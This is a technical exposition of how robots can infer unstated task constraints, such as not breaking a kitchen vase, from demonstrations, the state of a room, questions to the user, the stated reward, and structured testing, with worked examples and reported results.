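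The search also favours specifications with short descriptions, because a long enough one could fit any demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report that the method efficiently identifies a task from one or two demonstrations. This result depends largely on the preference for short descriptions, which may also lead the search to drop a frame condition that takes extra states to express.

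A faster approach builds the automaton directly from recurring events. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, use the example of a tower with a red and a yellow block at the base and a green one on top. The program groups similar partial states that occur often in the demonstrations and treats each group as a sub-goal, such as the red block being in its place. It then records the orders in which people reached the sub-goals and how often they used each. A robot can place the red block first, as most people do, or begin with the yellow one if the red isn't available yet.

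To find the sub-goals, the program discards every group that overlaps with the starting state of a demonstration. This removes many irrelevant details, but also any goal condition that was already satisfied. If the red block were already in place at the start of one demonstration, the program would discard that sub-goal even if people had put the block there in other demonstrations. For the same reason, a plate that started in the cupboard could never become part of the task.

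### Separating preferences from mistakes

All of these methods must assume something about how the demonstrator turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no amount of observation can supply this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, the process that turns a reward into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. A learner sees only the resulting behaviour p(R), and for every possible reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

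Consider three explanations of the detour around the vase:

- The demonstrator wants the vase intact and plans well.
- She wants the vase broken and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- She wants nothing at all and simply walks that way.

More demonstrations will not help, because the argument holds even if the learner can already predict what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the robot does, the learner cannot rule out a reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

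The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any correct explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program must be about as long as the shortest description of that behaviour. The explanation that she wants nothing and simply acts this way adds almost nothing to that length. They expect a sensible explanation to be longer, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs, so the explanation that she wants the vase broken is about as simple as the one that she wants it intact. They present parts of this argument as semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

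Some critics reply that the same argument would count against physics. Physicists also split what they observe into laws of nature and initial conditions, and they seem to manage with a preference for simplicity. The comparison is less reassuring for a robot that acts on the demonstrator's behalf. All three explanations predict that she will take another detour, so any of them is enough to predict her next trip, but the robot would protect the vase under one explanation and smash it under another.

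Armstrong and Mindermann say that designers must build in *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation alone cannot justify. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions and that designers could use them. Scobee and Sastry's method already excludes the perverse explanations because it fixes both the reward for the task and the way people choose between paths, and learns only the constraints. However, any error in the fixed parts can lead the method to infer a false constraint.

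Designers can also try to make the model of the demonstrator more accurate by including known biases, such as short-sighted planning, or by learning the model from data. Skalse (2025) considers an error-free model unrealistic. His thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives exact conditions for how far a demonstrator may depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

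Skalse also points out that the required accuracy depends on what the reward is for. A robot that only has to imitate the demonstrator can take the detour and spare the vase, even if it wrongly inferred a constraint about the vase when she was avoiding the slippery floor. The mistake matters once somebody moves the vase to the longer route, because the robot will then carry the cup across the slippery floor to protect a vase she may not care about.

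## Inferring conditions from the state the robot finds

A robot may have to start work in a kitchen where it has never watched anyone, so it can learn only from the state of the room. Shah and colleagues argue that this state is evidence of what people want, because people have been arranging the room to suit themselves. If Alice, the person in their examples, had wanted the vase broken, she could have broken it already.

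AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) illustrates the idea with an elaborate house of cards. A visitor who finds one in a room will take care not to knock it down, even without having seen one before, because somebody must have cared enough to build it. A robot can also infer tasks from the state it finds. In Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, for example, a robot that finds a basket of apples near an apple tree can infer that Alice wants apples picked.

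The state the robot finds can be stronger evidence than a before-and-after example, because it reflects a longer history. Suppose again that taking the short route past the kitchen vase breaks it half the time. An intact vase after one trip favours a constraint against breaking it by only 1.8 to 1. If the demonstrator made ten such trips before the robot arrived, and nobody replaced the vase, its survival favours the constraint by about 330 to 1. Evidence about the radio doesn't build up this way. Anyone can switch it off and on again, so finding it on shows little more than what somebody last did with it.

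### Averaging over possible pasts

Shah and colleagues call their algorithm *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*. It assumes that Alice has been acting for T steps and tends to choose actions that lead to high rewards, as in the action-by-action version of the maximum-entropy model. A possible past τ is a sequence of states and actions, and its probability is

p(τ | θ) = p(s₋T) · Π π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

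Here p(s₋T) is the probability that Alice began in state s₋T. The next factor, π, is the probability that somebody with reward weights θ chooses action aₜ in state sₜ, and P is the probability that this action leads to the next state. The robot sees only the last state, s₀, so the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

It then looks for the weights that make s₀ most probable, with a mild preference for small weights.

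The algorithm finds these weights by repeated small adjustments. Alice's past actions weren't observed, so the algorithm treats each possible past as a demonstration and computes the usual adjustment, by comparing what she does in that past with what the current weights predict. It then averages these adjustments, counting each past in proportion to its probability given s₀ and the current weights.

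Suppose the weight on broken vases starts at zero. The algorithm then predicts that Alice will sometimes break the vase. Nobody can mend a vase in this world, so if the vase is intact at the end, it was never broken. Some adjustments lower the weight and none raise it, so it falls below zero. When actions have uncertain results, the exact formula also corrects for luck, because Alice chose her actions without knowing their results.

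With five possible actions per step, there are almost 10 million sequences of ten actions. The algorithm groups pasts that pass through the same state at the same time, so it doesn't have to go through the sequences one by one. It still needs a list of every possible state, which limits it to small worlds.

### Five test worlds

Shah and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds. Alice acts first, and the robot then receives a stated reward that usually omits something she wants. The inferred reward would be a poor guide by itself, because it is likely to rank the state the robot found as the best one, so the robot would do nothing. They therefore added the two rewards:

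θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

θ_Alice contains the inferred weights, θ_spec the stated ones, and λ sets the balance between them. The table shows which methods produced the behaviour Alice wanted when the robot knew where she had started. The penalty on deviations is the distance from the features the robot found, and relative reachability uses the inaction baseline.

| World | Stated reward alone | Penalty on deviations | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
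|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Apples | no | no | no | yes |
| Batteries, easy | yes | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | yes |
| Batteries, hard | no | no | no | yes |
| Far-away vase | no | yes | yes | no |

In the first world, the robot had to reach a purple door without walking over a vase. Alice had avoided the vase, so the method gave broken vases a negative weight. It also gave carpets a small positive weight because her likely routes crossed them. She didn't care about carpets, but the mistake did no harm here.

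The second world adds a toy train that runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. With the penalty on deviations, the robot immediately broke the train to keep it in one place. The method that simulates the past gave the train's position no weight, because no preference about it helped to explain the state, and gave broken trains a negative weight. Relative reachability also protected the train, because nobody could repair it once it broke.

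In the apple world, the stated reward is zero, so the robot has to work out the task. The basket was empty when Alice started and held two apples when the robot arrived. The robot picked more apples when it simulated the past, but neither penalty gave it a reason to.

In the battery world, the train stops if it goes ten steps without a new battery, and nobody replaces used batteries. Alice started with two batteries and has one left. The stated reward covers reaching the purple door and, in the easy version only, keeping the train running. Both penalties count using a battery as damage, so with either one the robot let the train stop in the hard version. When the robot simulated the past, it succeeded in both versions. But it inferred both that Alice wants the train to run and that she dislikes batteries, because either preference explains the missing battery. In another house, a robot with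 the second preference might throw batteries away.

These results don't show that the method is better than penalties in general, because Shah and colleagues designed the worlds to display the method's properties. In the grid worlds that Krakovna and colleagues used to test penalties, nobody has spent time arranging things before the robot arrives, so the method would have little to learn from.

### A vase the person never went near

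In the last world, the vase is far from the shortest path between Alice's starting point and her goal, but on the robot's path. Alice would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. The method therefore gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked over the vase.

The robot spared the vase when it did not know where Alice had started and treated every starting state as equally likely. It did so because she might have started at the purple door, and her shortest path from there would have broken the vase.

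We can reproduce this effect in the kitchen. If the robot knows that the demonstrator walked to the cupboard from the sink, and that no sensible route from there passes the vase, the intact vase is no evidence for the constraint. Now suppose she is equally likely to have come from the sink or the table, and the four-step route from the table always breaks the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, the probability of finding it intact is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56, so an intact vase favours the constraint by 1.8 to 1.

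Shah and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty helps because the algorithm considers more varied pasts and is less likely to overfit to a few. But Alice started far from the vase, so the extra evidence comes from journeys she never made. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later used the same world to show what a robot cannot learn, and treated a weight near zero as correct. On that view, the robot needs a default for the vase, and either penalty would have supplied one.

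In the other worlds, not knowing the starting point changed the weights but not the robot's success. The weight on broken vases weakened because Alice had no chance to break a vase from many of the possible starting points. The false preference for carpets almost disappeared.

### Misjudging how long the person has been acting

The algorithm also needs a value for T, the number of steps Alice has taken. If T is too small, the robot learns little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If T is too large, the robot still tends to learn what not to do, since a vase that has survived longer seems to be stronger evidence that Alice cares about it.

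Overestimating how long Alice has been acting does more damage when the robot has to infer a task. If the robot assumes she collected only two apples in 100 steps, it will conclude that she didn't care much about apples. In the battery world, a 100-step past is possible only if she waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, and no reward function explains that wait well.

Shah and colleagues report that performance falls gradually towards that of the stated reward alone, so a wrong T did not make the robot worse than it would have been without the method. They caution that this may hold only in their grid worlds, because real people follow long plans and the robot might see only part of one. The tests were also unlikely to expose harm from overestimating T, because the true reward penalized breaking the vases. A robot with exaggerated evidence that Alice cared about them would still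 score well. In a kitchen where the vase survived one trip by luck, assuming ten trips would turn odds of 1.8 to 1 into 330 to 1.

### What the state cannot show

The method depends on a correct model of how the world changes by itself. If the model doesn't include milk going sour, a robot that finds sour milk will conclude that somebody soured it on purpose. Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm a perfect model and noted that a robot cannot learn one from a single state. They also wrote the features by hand, including the number of broken vases.

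People want some conditions that nobody created. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which is there in spite of what people do, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but a more important one for more capable systems.

An unwanted state can also persist because nobody has had time to change it. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, which makes it hard to infer how clean he wants it. They add that several people's actions shape most places, while the algorithm assumes only one person. If one housemate wants the radio on and another keeps switching it off, its state depends on both of them.

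### Separating the task from the frame conditions

The inferred reward usually favours leaving things as they are, but people give a robot instructions because they want something changed. Suppose the kitchen's owner left a cup on the table after drinking coffee. From the state of the room, the robot infers a reward of 5 points for a cup on the table and −3 for a broken vase. The stated reward is still 10 points for a cup in the cupboard and −1 for each step. With λ = 1, leaving the cup alone earns 5 points, the long route 4 and the short route 3, so the robot leaves the cup on the table. With λ = 2, the totals are 5, 8 and 9, so it takes the short route and breaks the vase. The robot puts the cup away without breaking the vase only if λ is between 1.25 and 1.5.

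Shah and colleagues also tried using the stated reward as a first guess at Alice's preferences and having the algorithm adjust that guess to fit the state. This performed about as well as addition, though addition was perhaps slightly more robust. They point out that the guess is unrealistic, since Alice's instruction probably asks for a change to a state she has already arranged to suit her.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, treat such a conflict as a sign that at least one of the rewards is wrong. Their method simulates behaviour under each reward, mixes the two sets of behaviour in varying proportions, and infers the reward that would explain each mixture. This gives the robot a range of plausible rewards instead of a single sum of the two. Following any of them is expected to earn at least as much true reward as following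 the worse of the two original rewards.

In the test world, a robot can turn flour into dough and dough into either cake or toast. When one reward favours cake and the other toast, the robot should make the dough and then stop, because it can't tell which to make. The new method and a variant of it were the least likely to let the larger reward override the smaller, though sometimes the robot did nothing. In a test where one reward was inferred from the state of the kitchen, both rewards favoured cake, and simply adding them worked as well.

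For frame conditions, Shah and colleagues propose a more direct solution. They would split the inferred reward into the task Alice was doing and the conditions she observed while doing it, and keep only the second part:

θ_Alice = θ_task + θ_frame

θ_final = θ_frame + λ · θ_spec

In the kitchen, the 5 points for a cup on the table would belong to the task of drinking coffee, and the penalty for a broken vase would belong to the frame. Without the 5 points, and with λ = 1, doing nothing earns 0, the short route earns 3 and the long route earns 4. So the robot now takes the long route, putting the cup away without breaking the vase. Any positive λ below 1.5 gives the same result.

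A single number for each feature doesn't distinguish frame conditions from task rewards. Shah and colleagues suggest, but did not test, modelling the state as the work of one person with several goals, or of several people with different goals. The goals would share the same frame conditions but have different task rewards.

Related methods separate the two parts using demonstrations. Chou and colleagues had already looked for constraints shared across tasks. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example that a kitchen robot should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They warn that constraint learning typically produces constraints that forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do, and they use varied tasks to narrow them. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common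 Sense Reward* (2024), the reward for each task is a known task reward plus a single "common-sense" reward, which the program learns from demonstrations of all the tasks together. This resembles the proposed split, but it requires demonstrations and a known reward for each task, and a robot that has only the state of the kitchen has neither.

### From grid worlds to simulated robots

Lindner and colleagues adapted the method to worlds with too many states to list. Their program, Deep RLSP, samples possible pasts by working backwards from the observed state. It trains one neural network to guess which action came last and another to guess the state before that action. It then makes three calculations:

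1. It simulates backwards from the observed state and totals the features along the way.
2. It simulates forwards from where those pasts began, with a person who follows the current reward, and totals the features again.
3. It adjusts the weights by the difference between the two totals.

If the current reward favours broken vases, the forward simulation will break a vase that was intact in the backward one, and the adjustment will reduce the reward for breaking it.

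The program also learns its features by training a network to encode each state as 30 numbers and reconstruct the state from them. It learns the features separately from the reward because one state contains too little information to determine both. An unconstrained reward network could assign reward to the observed state and nothing else.

The tests used simulated bodies in the physics program MuJoCo: a pendulum to balance, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. The researchers first trained a controller on the true reward, then gave Deep RLSP one, ten or 50 states sampled from its behaviour. They compared the results with a simpler method that skips the past and rewards states whose features resemble the average of the observed ones. The table gives average scores over three runs:

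| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP, 1 state | Deep RLSP, 10 states | Simple averaging, 1 state | Simple averaging, 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 6 | 3 |
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,466 | 6,245 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 12,443 | 12,829 |
| Hop, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,998 | 2,537 | 3,103 |

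Deep RLSP scored about the same or lower with fifty states as with ten. The standard errors of its pendulum scores are almost as large as the averages, as we would expect if one run in three succeeded and the other two failed. On the hopper, when a fall ended the attempt instead of incurring a penalty, Deep RLSP scored 68 with one state, compared with 3,274 for the controller trained on the true reward.

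Simple averaging did better than simulating the past at running backwards, and slightly better at hopping. Each state includes the joints' speeds as well as their positions, and Lindner and colleagues conclude that a single state already specifies the direction of running very well.

Simulating the past helped more with unusual skills. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg fairly well, while simple averaging did not. Jumping was harder, and Deep RLSP took 50 states to match the original jump relatively closely. The researchers judged both skills by watching videos, because their attempt to measure similarity to the original skills was inconclusive.

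None of these body-control tasks involved frame conditions. To test those, Lindner and colleagues returned to the grid worlds and hand-written features, where Deep RLSP behaved like the original algorithm. Simple averaging failed to protect the vase because the relevant feature counted broken vases. It was zero in the observed state, so it got a weight of zero. A feature that counted intact vases would probably have fixed this.

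They set the weight on the inferred reward by increasing it until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they had deliberately written stated rewards that led to bad behaviour. In a real kitchen, nobody can assume that the first change in behaviour is an improvement.

The networks that simulate backwards were also hard to train. Their errors accumulated, so the researchers limited the simulated past to ten steps, and runs of up to 30 steps gave worse results. Ten steps may be enough to learn how a cheetah balances, but not to learn how people have treated a vase. The program also needs an accurate forward simulator, since the rewards it inferred using a learned forward model did not carry over to the actual environment.

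No known work up to 2026 has tested simulating the past outside a simulated environment, though such a test may exist. The closest later work is *PARSEC*, a benchmark presented in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), in which a robot must put objects away according to a user's preferences. The robot learns these preferences from earlier observations of the user's arrangements and from the objects already in place. It could learn that plates belong in the cupboard, which would help to separate "required value" from "keep". But learning where objects belong does not require working out what the user had a chance to change, so it would not provide the same evidence about the vase as simulating the past would.

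*Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks* (2023) used a real robot, which moved a mug to suit each of two users. The researchers had made a table of the users' preferences for eight objects, so the robot didn't have to infer them from the room.

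## Asking, acting cautiously and testing

Even together, the demonstrations and the state of the room may not show whether the radio matters. The robot can then ask someone, or choose a plan that is acceptable either way. Neither precaution helps if the robot has confidently learned the wrong thing, so someone should also test it before relying on it.

### Asking only about features that a plan would change

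Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of a robot's environment into three groups: free features, which the robot may change; locked features, which it must never change; and unknown features, which could be either. The robot treats unknown features as locked by default and asks the user for permission to change them.

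Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, a planner rejects any plan in which a protected or unknown feature differs from its starting value at any point. This is stricter than "keep", which allows a feature to change during the task if it changes back by the end. They treat "keep" as an extension.

Suppose the kitchen robot has three routes to the cupboard, and does not know the status of any of the nine unchanged features:

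| Route | Change on the way | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps | breaks the vase | 6 |
| Five steps | unplugs the radio | 5 |
| Six steps | none | 4 |

The robot finds out which features to ask about by planning repeatedly:

1. With nothing protected, the best plan is the four-step route, which changes the vase.
2. With the vase protected, the best plan is the five-step route, which changes the radio.
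3. With both protected, the best plan is the six-step route. It changes nothing, so the search ends.

Protecting only the radio requires no further planning, because the four-step route doesn't affect it. The robot never has to consider the other seven features, so it needs two questions instead of nine and three plans instead of 512 (one for each set of features that might be protected). If it asks about the vase first and the owner doesn't mind losing it, the robot doesn't need the second question.

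Zhang and colleagues prove that this search finds every feature that could affect the best plan. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch and might dirty a carpet, move boxes or open doors on the way. Four of these features are relevant, and the search can skip 11 of their 16 subsets. The robot never needs to ask about one box and one door, because no best plan would touch them whatever the user said about the other features. In the worst case, though, the number of plans to compute doubles with each additional relevant feature.

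The robot uses these questions only to ask for permission to change something. If the plate starts on the table, none of the three routes involves moving it, so the robot leaves it there without asking, even if the owner wants all the crockery put away. The method reduces the number of questions about "free" and "keep", but it does not look for goal conditions that the examples left out.

### When the robot can ask only once

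Zhang and colleagues also consider a robot that may interrupt its user once, to ask about a limited number of features. They choose the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, the most the robot could lose by asking that question instead of another of the same size.

If the kitchen robot can ask about only one feature, it asks about the vase, because that risks losing 1 point, while asking about the radio risks losing 2. The 1-point loss occurs if the vase is protected and the radio is free, since asking about the radio would have allowed the 5-point route instead of the 4-point one. The 2-point loss occurs if the vase is free and the radio is protected.

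Most owners would find this choice odd. If there is a 5% chance that the vase is free and a 90% chance that the radio is, asking about the vase gains 0.1 points on average and asking about the radio gains 0.9. Maximum regret ignores these probabilities, so it is useful when nobody knows them but wastes information when they are available.

In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, the method always found a question with the smallest maximum regret. A greedy method often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few features. The gap between the two methods was widest when the robot had to choose four of ten relevant features.

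Sometimes the robot knows no safe plan. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) look for the fewest questions the robot can ask to either find one or show that none exists. Suppose the kitchen robot's wheels are wet, so every route wets the floor. To get past, it must also unplug either the radio or the lamp. The owner accepts a wet floor with probability 0.5, and accepts unplugging each appliance with probability 0.6.

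Starting with the floor takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out every plan at once. Starting with the radio or the lamp takes 2.24, even though a "yes" is more likely. The method therefore scores each question by how much progress it is likely to make towards both possible conclusions. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, it needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, which took about 41 seconds to compute each question when there were 14 carpets.

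Both papers assume that the answer about one feature gives no information about another. A person told that one box is fragile would probably be careful with the box beside it, but a robot that relies on this assumption would have to ask about the second box too.

### Questions that people can answer

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, studied which questions people ask when they learn a task. Twelve volunteers watched two videos of each of four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles to make a "sandwich", and then asked the experimenter an average of about 41 questions each. Of these, 82% concerned a feature of the task, 14% asked whether an action was correct, and 4% asked for another demonstration. Most of the questions could be answered with "yes" or "no".

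The wording of questions about unchanged features matters. "Does the plate have to be in the cupboard?" resembles many of the volunteers' questions, but an owner may answer "yes" under either the "keep" or the "required value" reading. To separate all three readings, the robot can first ask whether it may take the plate out of the cupboard and, if not, whether it should put the plate away when it finds it on the table. Nine features would need up to 18 such questions, and any set of yes/no questions would need at least 15 in the worst case to distinguish all 19,683 specifications. Most people would lose patience with that many questions for a task involving a single cup.

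In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a drink. Simon then asked two scripted questions about each skill:

| Kind of question | Example | Time to ask | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this correct? | Simon pours cereal in a new way | 14.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Can you show me? | Simon holds the salt in a new position | 7.4 s | 24.1 s |
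| Does this feature matter? | Simon asks about the bottle's starting angle | 9.6 s | 7.2 s |

Thirteen of the 18 participants considered the feature questions the smartest. Ten found it easiest to judge whether a movement was correct, but the differences in ease were not statistically significant. Simon asked a different kind of question for each skill, so the skill may have influenced the ratings.

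If a robot has to perform an action before asking whether it was correct, it may do damage. Cakmak and Thomaz mention spilled cereal, and a robot that asked about the vase this way would break it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020) instead proposes asking "what if?" questions about imagined behaviour.

Some people also misunderstood Simon, and five needed the experimenter to repeat at least one feature question. One participant could not answer "yes" or "no" about pouring from different heights because the answer depended on the circumstances. Another answered "yes" but later explained that this was true only for a full box of cereal, so a robot that recorded a plain "yes" would apply it to half-empty boxes too.

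People also tire of questions. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* describes user studies in which a robot's constant questions made the interaction undesirable. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, tried three schedules: a question at every turn, questions only under certain conditions, and questions only when the teacher invited them. Teachers sometimes ignored questions they thought were bad, so a robot cannot count on an answer.

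Zhang and colleagues' default works well if the owner ignores the question or doesn't know the answer, because the feature stays protected and the robot takes the six-step route. The robot loses at most 2 points this way, so the question is worth asking only if the interruption bothers the owner less than two extra steps do. The default doesn't help if the owner gives a wrong answer, so the robot will break the vase if a distracted owner says "yes" about it.

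A robot also cannot ask about something its model leaves out. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), a robot pushes a box over a rug without knowing that this makes the rug dirty. The paper considers two remedies, learning from the user's feedback and changing the environment. In the kitchen, an owner who saw the first near miss could report it or move the vase.

### How often a robot must surprise its user

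A robot can wait for complaints instead of asking in advance. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) calculates how many complaints the robot might need. The paper assumes that one person gives the robot a series of tasks, and that the reward in each task is θ + R, where R is the known reward for the task and θ contains the preferences the person brings to every task, such as not breaking things. Shah and colleagues later proposed a similar split between task and frame.

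In each task, the robot proposes a way of behaving. If this is worse than the best behaviour by more than a tolerance ε, the person is "surprised" and demonstrates what to do. The robot keeps track of a region of possible values for θ, shaped like a stretched ball, and acts as if the centre were correct. A surprise shows that the true values lie on one side of the centre, so the robot discards the other half and draws a new region around what is left. With *d* features, the number of surprises is at most

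2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

For ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, with every weight between −1 and 1, this bound is about 1,065 surprises. For 100 features it is about 121,000. These bounds cover the worst possible sequence of tasks, so an ordinary household should cause far fewer surprises. But Amin and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, the worst-case number of surprises must grow at least in proportion to the number of features. An opponent can set up each task so that the robot has to guess whether one feature is worth more or less than some amount. The robot guesses wrong about half the time, and the opponent then repeats this with finer distinctions.

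The guarantee limits the robot's mistakes but does not ensure that it will learn θ. If every task is to put away the same cup, one demonstration is enough, and the robot may never find out about the radio. It will make a mistake about the radio only when a task makes the radio relevant.

The robot learns much faster if it can choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues describe an artificial world in which the robot can, in every state, either stay put or move to a reference state worth nothing. By adjusting the known reward R, the robot can test in one task whether each weight is above or below a chosen value. Four such tasks narrow every weight to within 0.1, however many features there are. The robot can't choose tasks this freely in a kitchen, because the owner is unlikely to rearrange it for each test or to demonstrate the right response to ten artificial trade-offs at once.

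The harm a surprise does depends on when the person notices the mistake. In the basic version, the robot only proposes its behaviour, so an attentive owner can object before the vase breaks. In a more realistic version, the robot acts, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour from the point where it went wrong. A single demonstration may be unrepresentative, so the robot has to collect several mistakes before each update, and the guaranteed limit on the number of mistakes is much higher.

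### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A robot that cannot ask can still learn something from the reward it was given, if it also knows what the designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward function on a map of grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward function does not penalize because Alice never thought of it.

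Read literally, her reward function permits driving through lava. But on the map she used, every possible weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour, so her omission reveals nothing about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the task of working back from the stated reward to the intended one *inverse reward design*. They take the probability that a designer with true weights w\* writes down the weights w̃ to be

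P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ)])

Here φ(ξ) lists the feature totals of a path ξ, and E is the average over the paths that a robot following w̃ would take in the designer's original setting. The exponent is therefore the true value of the behaviour the designer would have seen, multiplied by β, which measures how good she is at writing rewards.

Suppose the kitchen's owner chooses between a reward with no vase penalty and one with a penalty of 3 points, and that β is 1. If the vase was on the short route when she chose, leaving out the penalty would send the robot through it. An owner who doesn't care about the vase would leave the penalty out with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴) ≈ 0.88, and one who loses 3 points when it breaks would do so with probability e³/(e³ + e⁴) ≈ 0.27. The omission is therefore 3.3 times as likely if she doesn't care about the vase. If the vase was on a high shelf when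 she chose, both probabilities are 0.5 and the omission is not evidence either way.

The robot can now list the rewards that remain plausible and choose the path whose worst score is highest. If the vase has just been moved to the short route, penalties of 0, 3 and 10 points might all be plausible. The short route then scores 6, 3 or −4, and the long one scores 4 in every case, so the robot takes the long one. Averaging the scores instead would amount to planning with a single reward, so the robot's uncertainty would no longer affect its choice.

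Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this approach on simulated maps called Lavaland. The original maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the cells in the new maps were lava. In the easier tests, the robot had a feature for lava that had never been active before. It reliably avoided lava, but a robot that took the reward literally often did not. In another test, two sensors whose readings had always matched gave different readings for some cells, and the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

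The harder tests gave the robot 50 numbers for each cell and no feature for lava. When the designer's reward was based directly on these numbers, the cautious robot did almost as well as before. When the reward was based on a program that classified each cell as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse. The program sometimes labelled lava as a target. All these tests used simulated designers, whose errors were of a kind the method assumes.

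### The cost of too much caution

A robot that plans for the worst avoids anything unfamiliar, even what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". In the kitchen, it would not shut an open drawer on its way past if any plausible reward function made this bad. When the robot knows nothing about any feature, worst-case planning is hard to distinguish from leaving everything as it is.

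Finding the worst case also requires a reference point, because adding the same amount to every path's score under one possible reward can change which reward looks worst without changing which paths that reward favours. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. If the robot compares every path with its starting state, it tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. They got the best results by comparing paths with typical behaviour in the designer's original setting, which makes the robot fall back on what it would have done there. The choice of reference point is another default, and they expect the best one to vary with the situation.

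Minimizing maximum regret, as Zhang and colleagues do for questions, can make the robot less timid. Suppose the radio's cable crosses the short route and the plausible penalty for unplugging it is 0 or 3 points:

| Route | Score with no penalty | Score with a 3-point penalty | Worst score | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Worst-case planning selects the long route, while minimizing regret selects the short one, because the robot risks losing only 1 point by taking it. If the penalty for a vase might be 10 points, the short route has a maximum regret of 8 and both methods select the long route. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared the two methods while a program was still asking about a user's rewards. Plans that minimized regret came much closer to the best plan under the user's true rewards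 but took considerably longer to compute.

This works in the kitchen only because the robot already knows that a broken vase could be worse than a silent radio. Without such information, both features have the same range of penalties and the robot treats them alike. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. The robot can use a cautious plan to decide what to ask about. It can take a detour that adds two steps without asking, but it should ask if the detour adds fifty.

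### Testing one unchanged feature at a time

Someone who wants to know what the robot has learned can test it without looking inside its program:

1. Write down the changes the task permits. Here, only the cup's position may change.
2. Arrange the kitchen as in the original example and record as many features as possible, including some that the robot doesn't record.
3. Let the robot do the task, record everything again and list every change that step 1 does not permit.
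4. Restore the kitchen, give one of the nine unchanged features the opposite starting value and repeat the test. Do this for each feature in turn.
5. For each feature, arrange the kitchen so that changing it would save the robot some steps, and test again.

Suppose the robot has learned "required value" for the plate, "keep" for the radio and "free" for everything else. Some of the tests might turn out like this:

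| Starting state | Unrequested changes | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | none | very little |
| Plate on the table | plate moved to the cupboard | the plate has a required value |
| Radio off | none | the radio does not have to be on |
| Door locked | door left unlocked | the robot does not keep the lock as it was |
| Vase on the short route | vase broken | the vase is free |
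| Radio cable on the short route | none | the robot protects the radio |

The fourth step distinguishes "required value" from "keep", and the fifth distinguishes "keep" from "free". Without the fifth step, a robot that treats the vase as "free" might pass only because its task didn't require going near it.

Nineteen runs are enough to test each of the nine features both ways, but not to find rules that link features, such as one that requires the radio to be off when the window is open. Finding rules that link two features means checking 36 pairs. A few runs can also miss side effects that happen only some of the time. If ten runs produce no side effects, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (at the 95% confidence level), and it takes about 300 runs without any to show that the rate is below 1%.

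The tester should also compare the kitchen before and after an equally long period in which the robot stands still. Otherwise, changes the robot didn't cause, such as the cat emptying its bowl, may be wrongly attributed to it. Comparing only the states before and after a task also misses anything the robot changed and then restored. If the robot leaves the front door open while it works and shuts it at the end, the two records of the door will match even if the cat has escaped.

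### How imitation fails in altered settings

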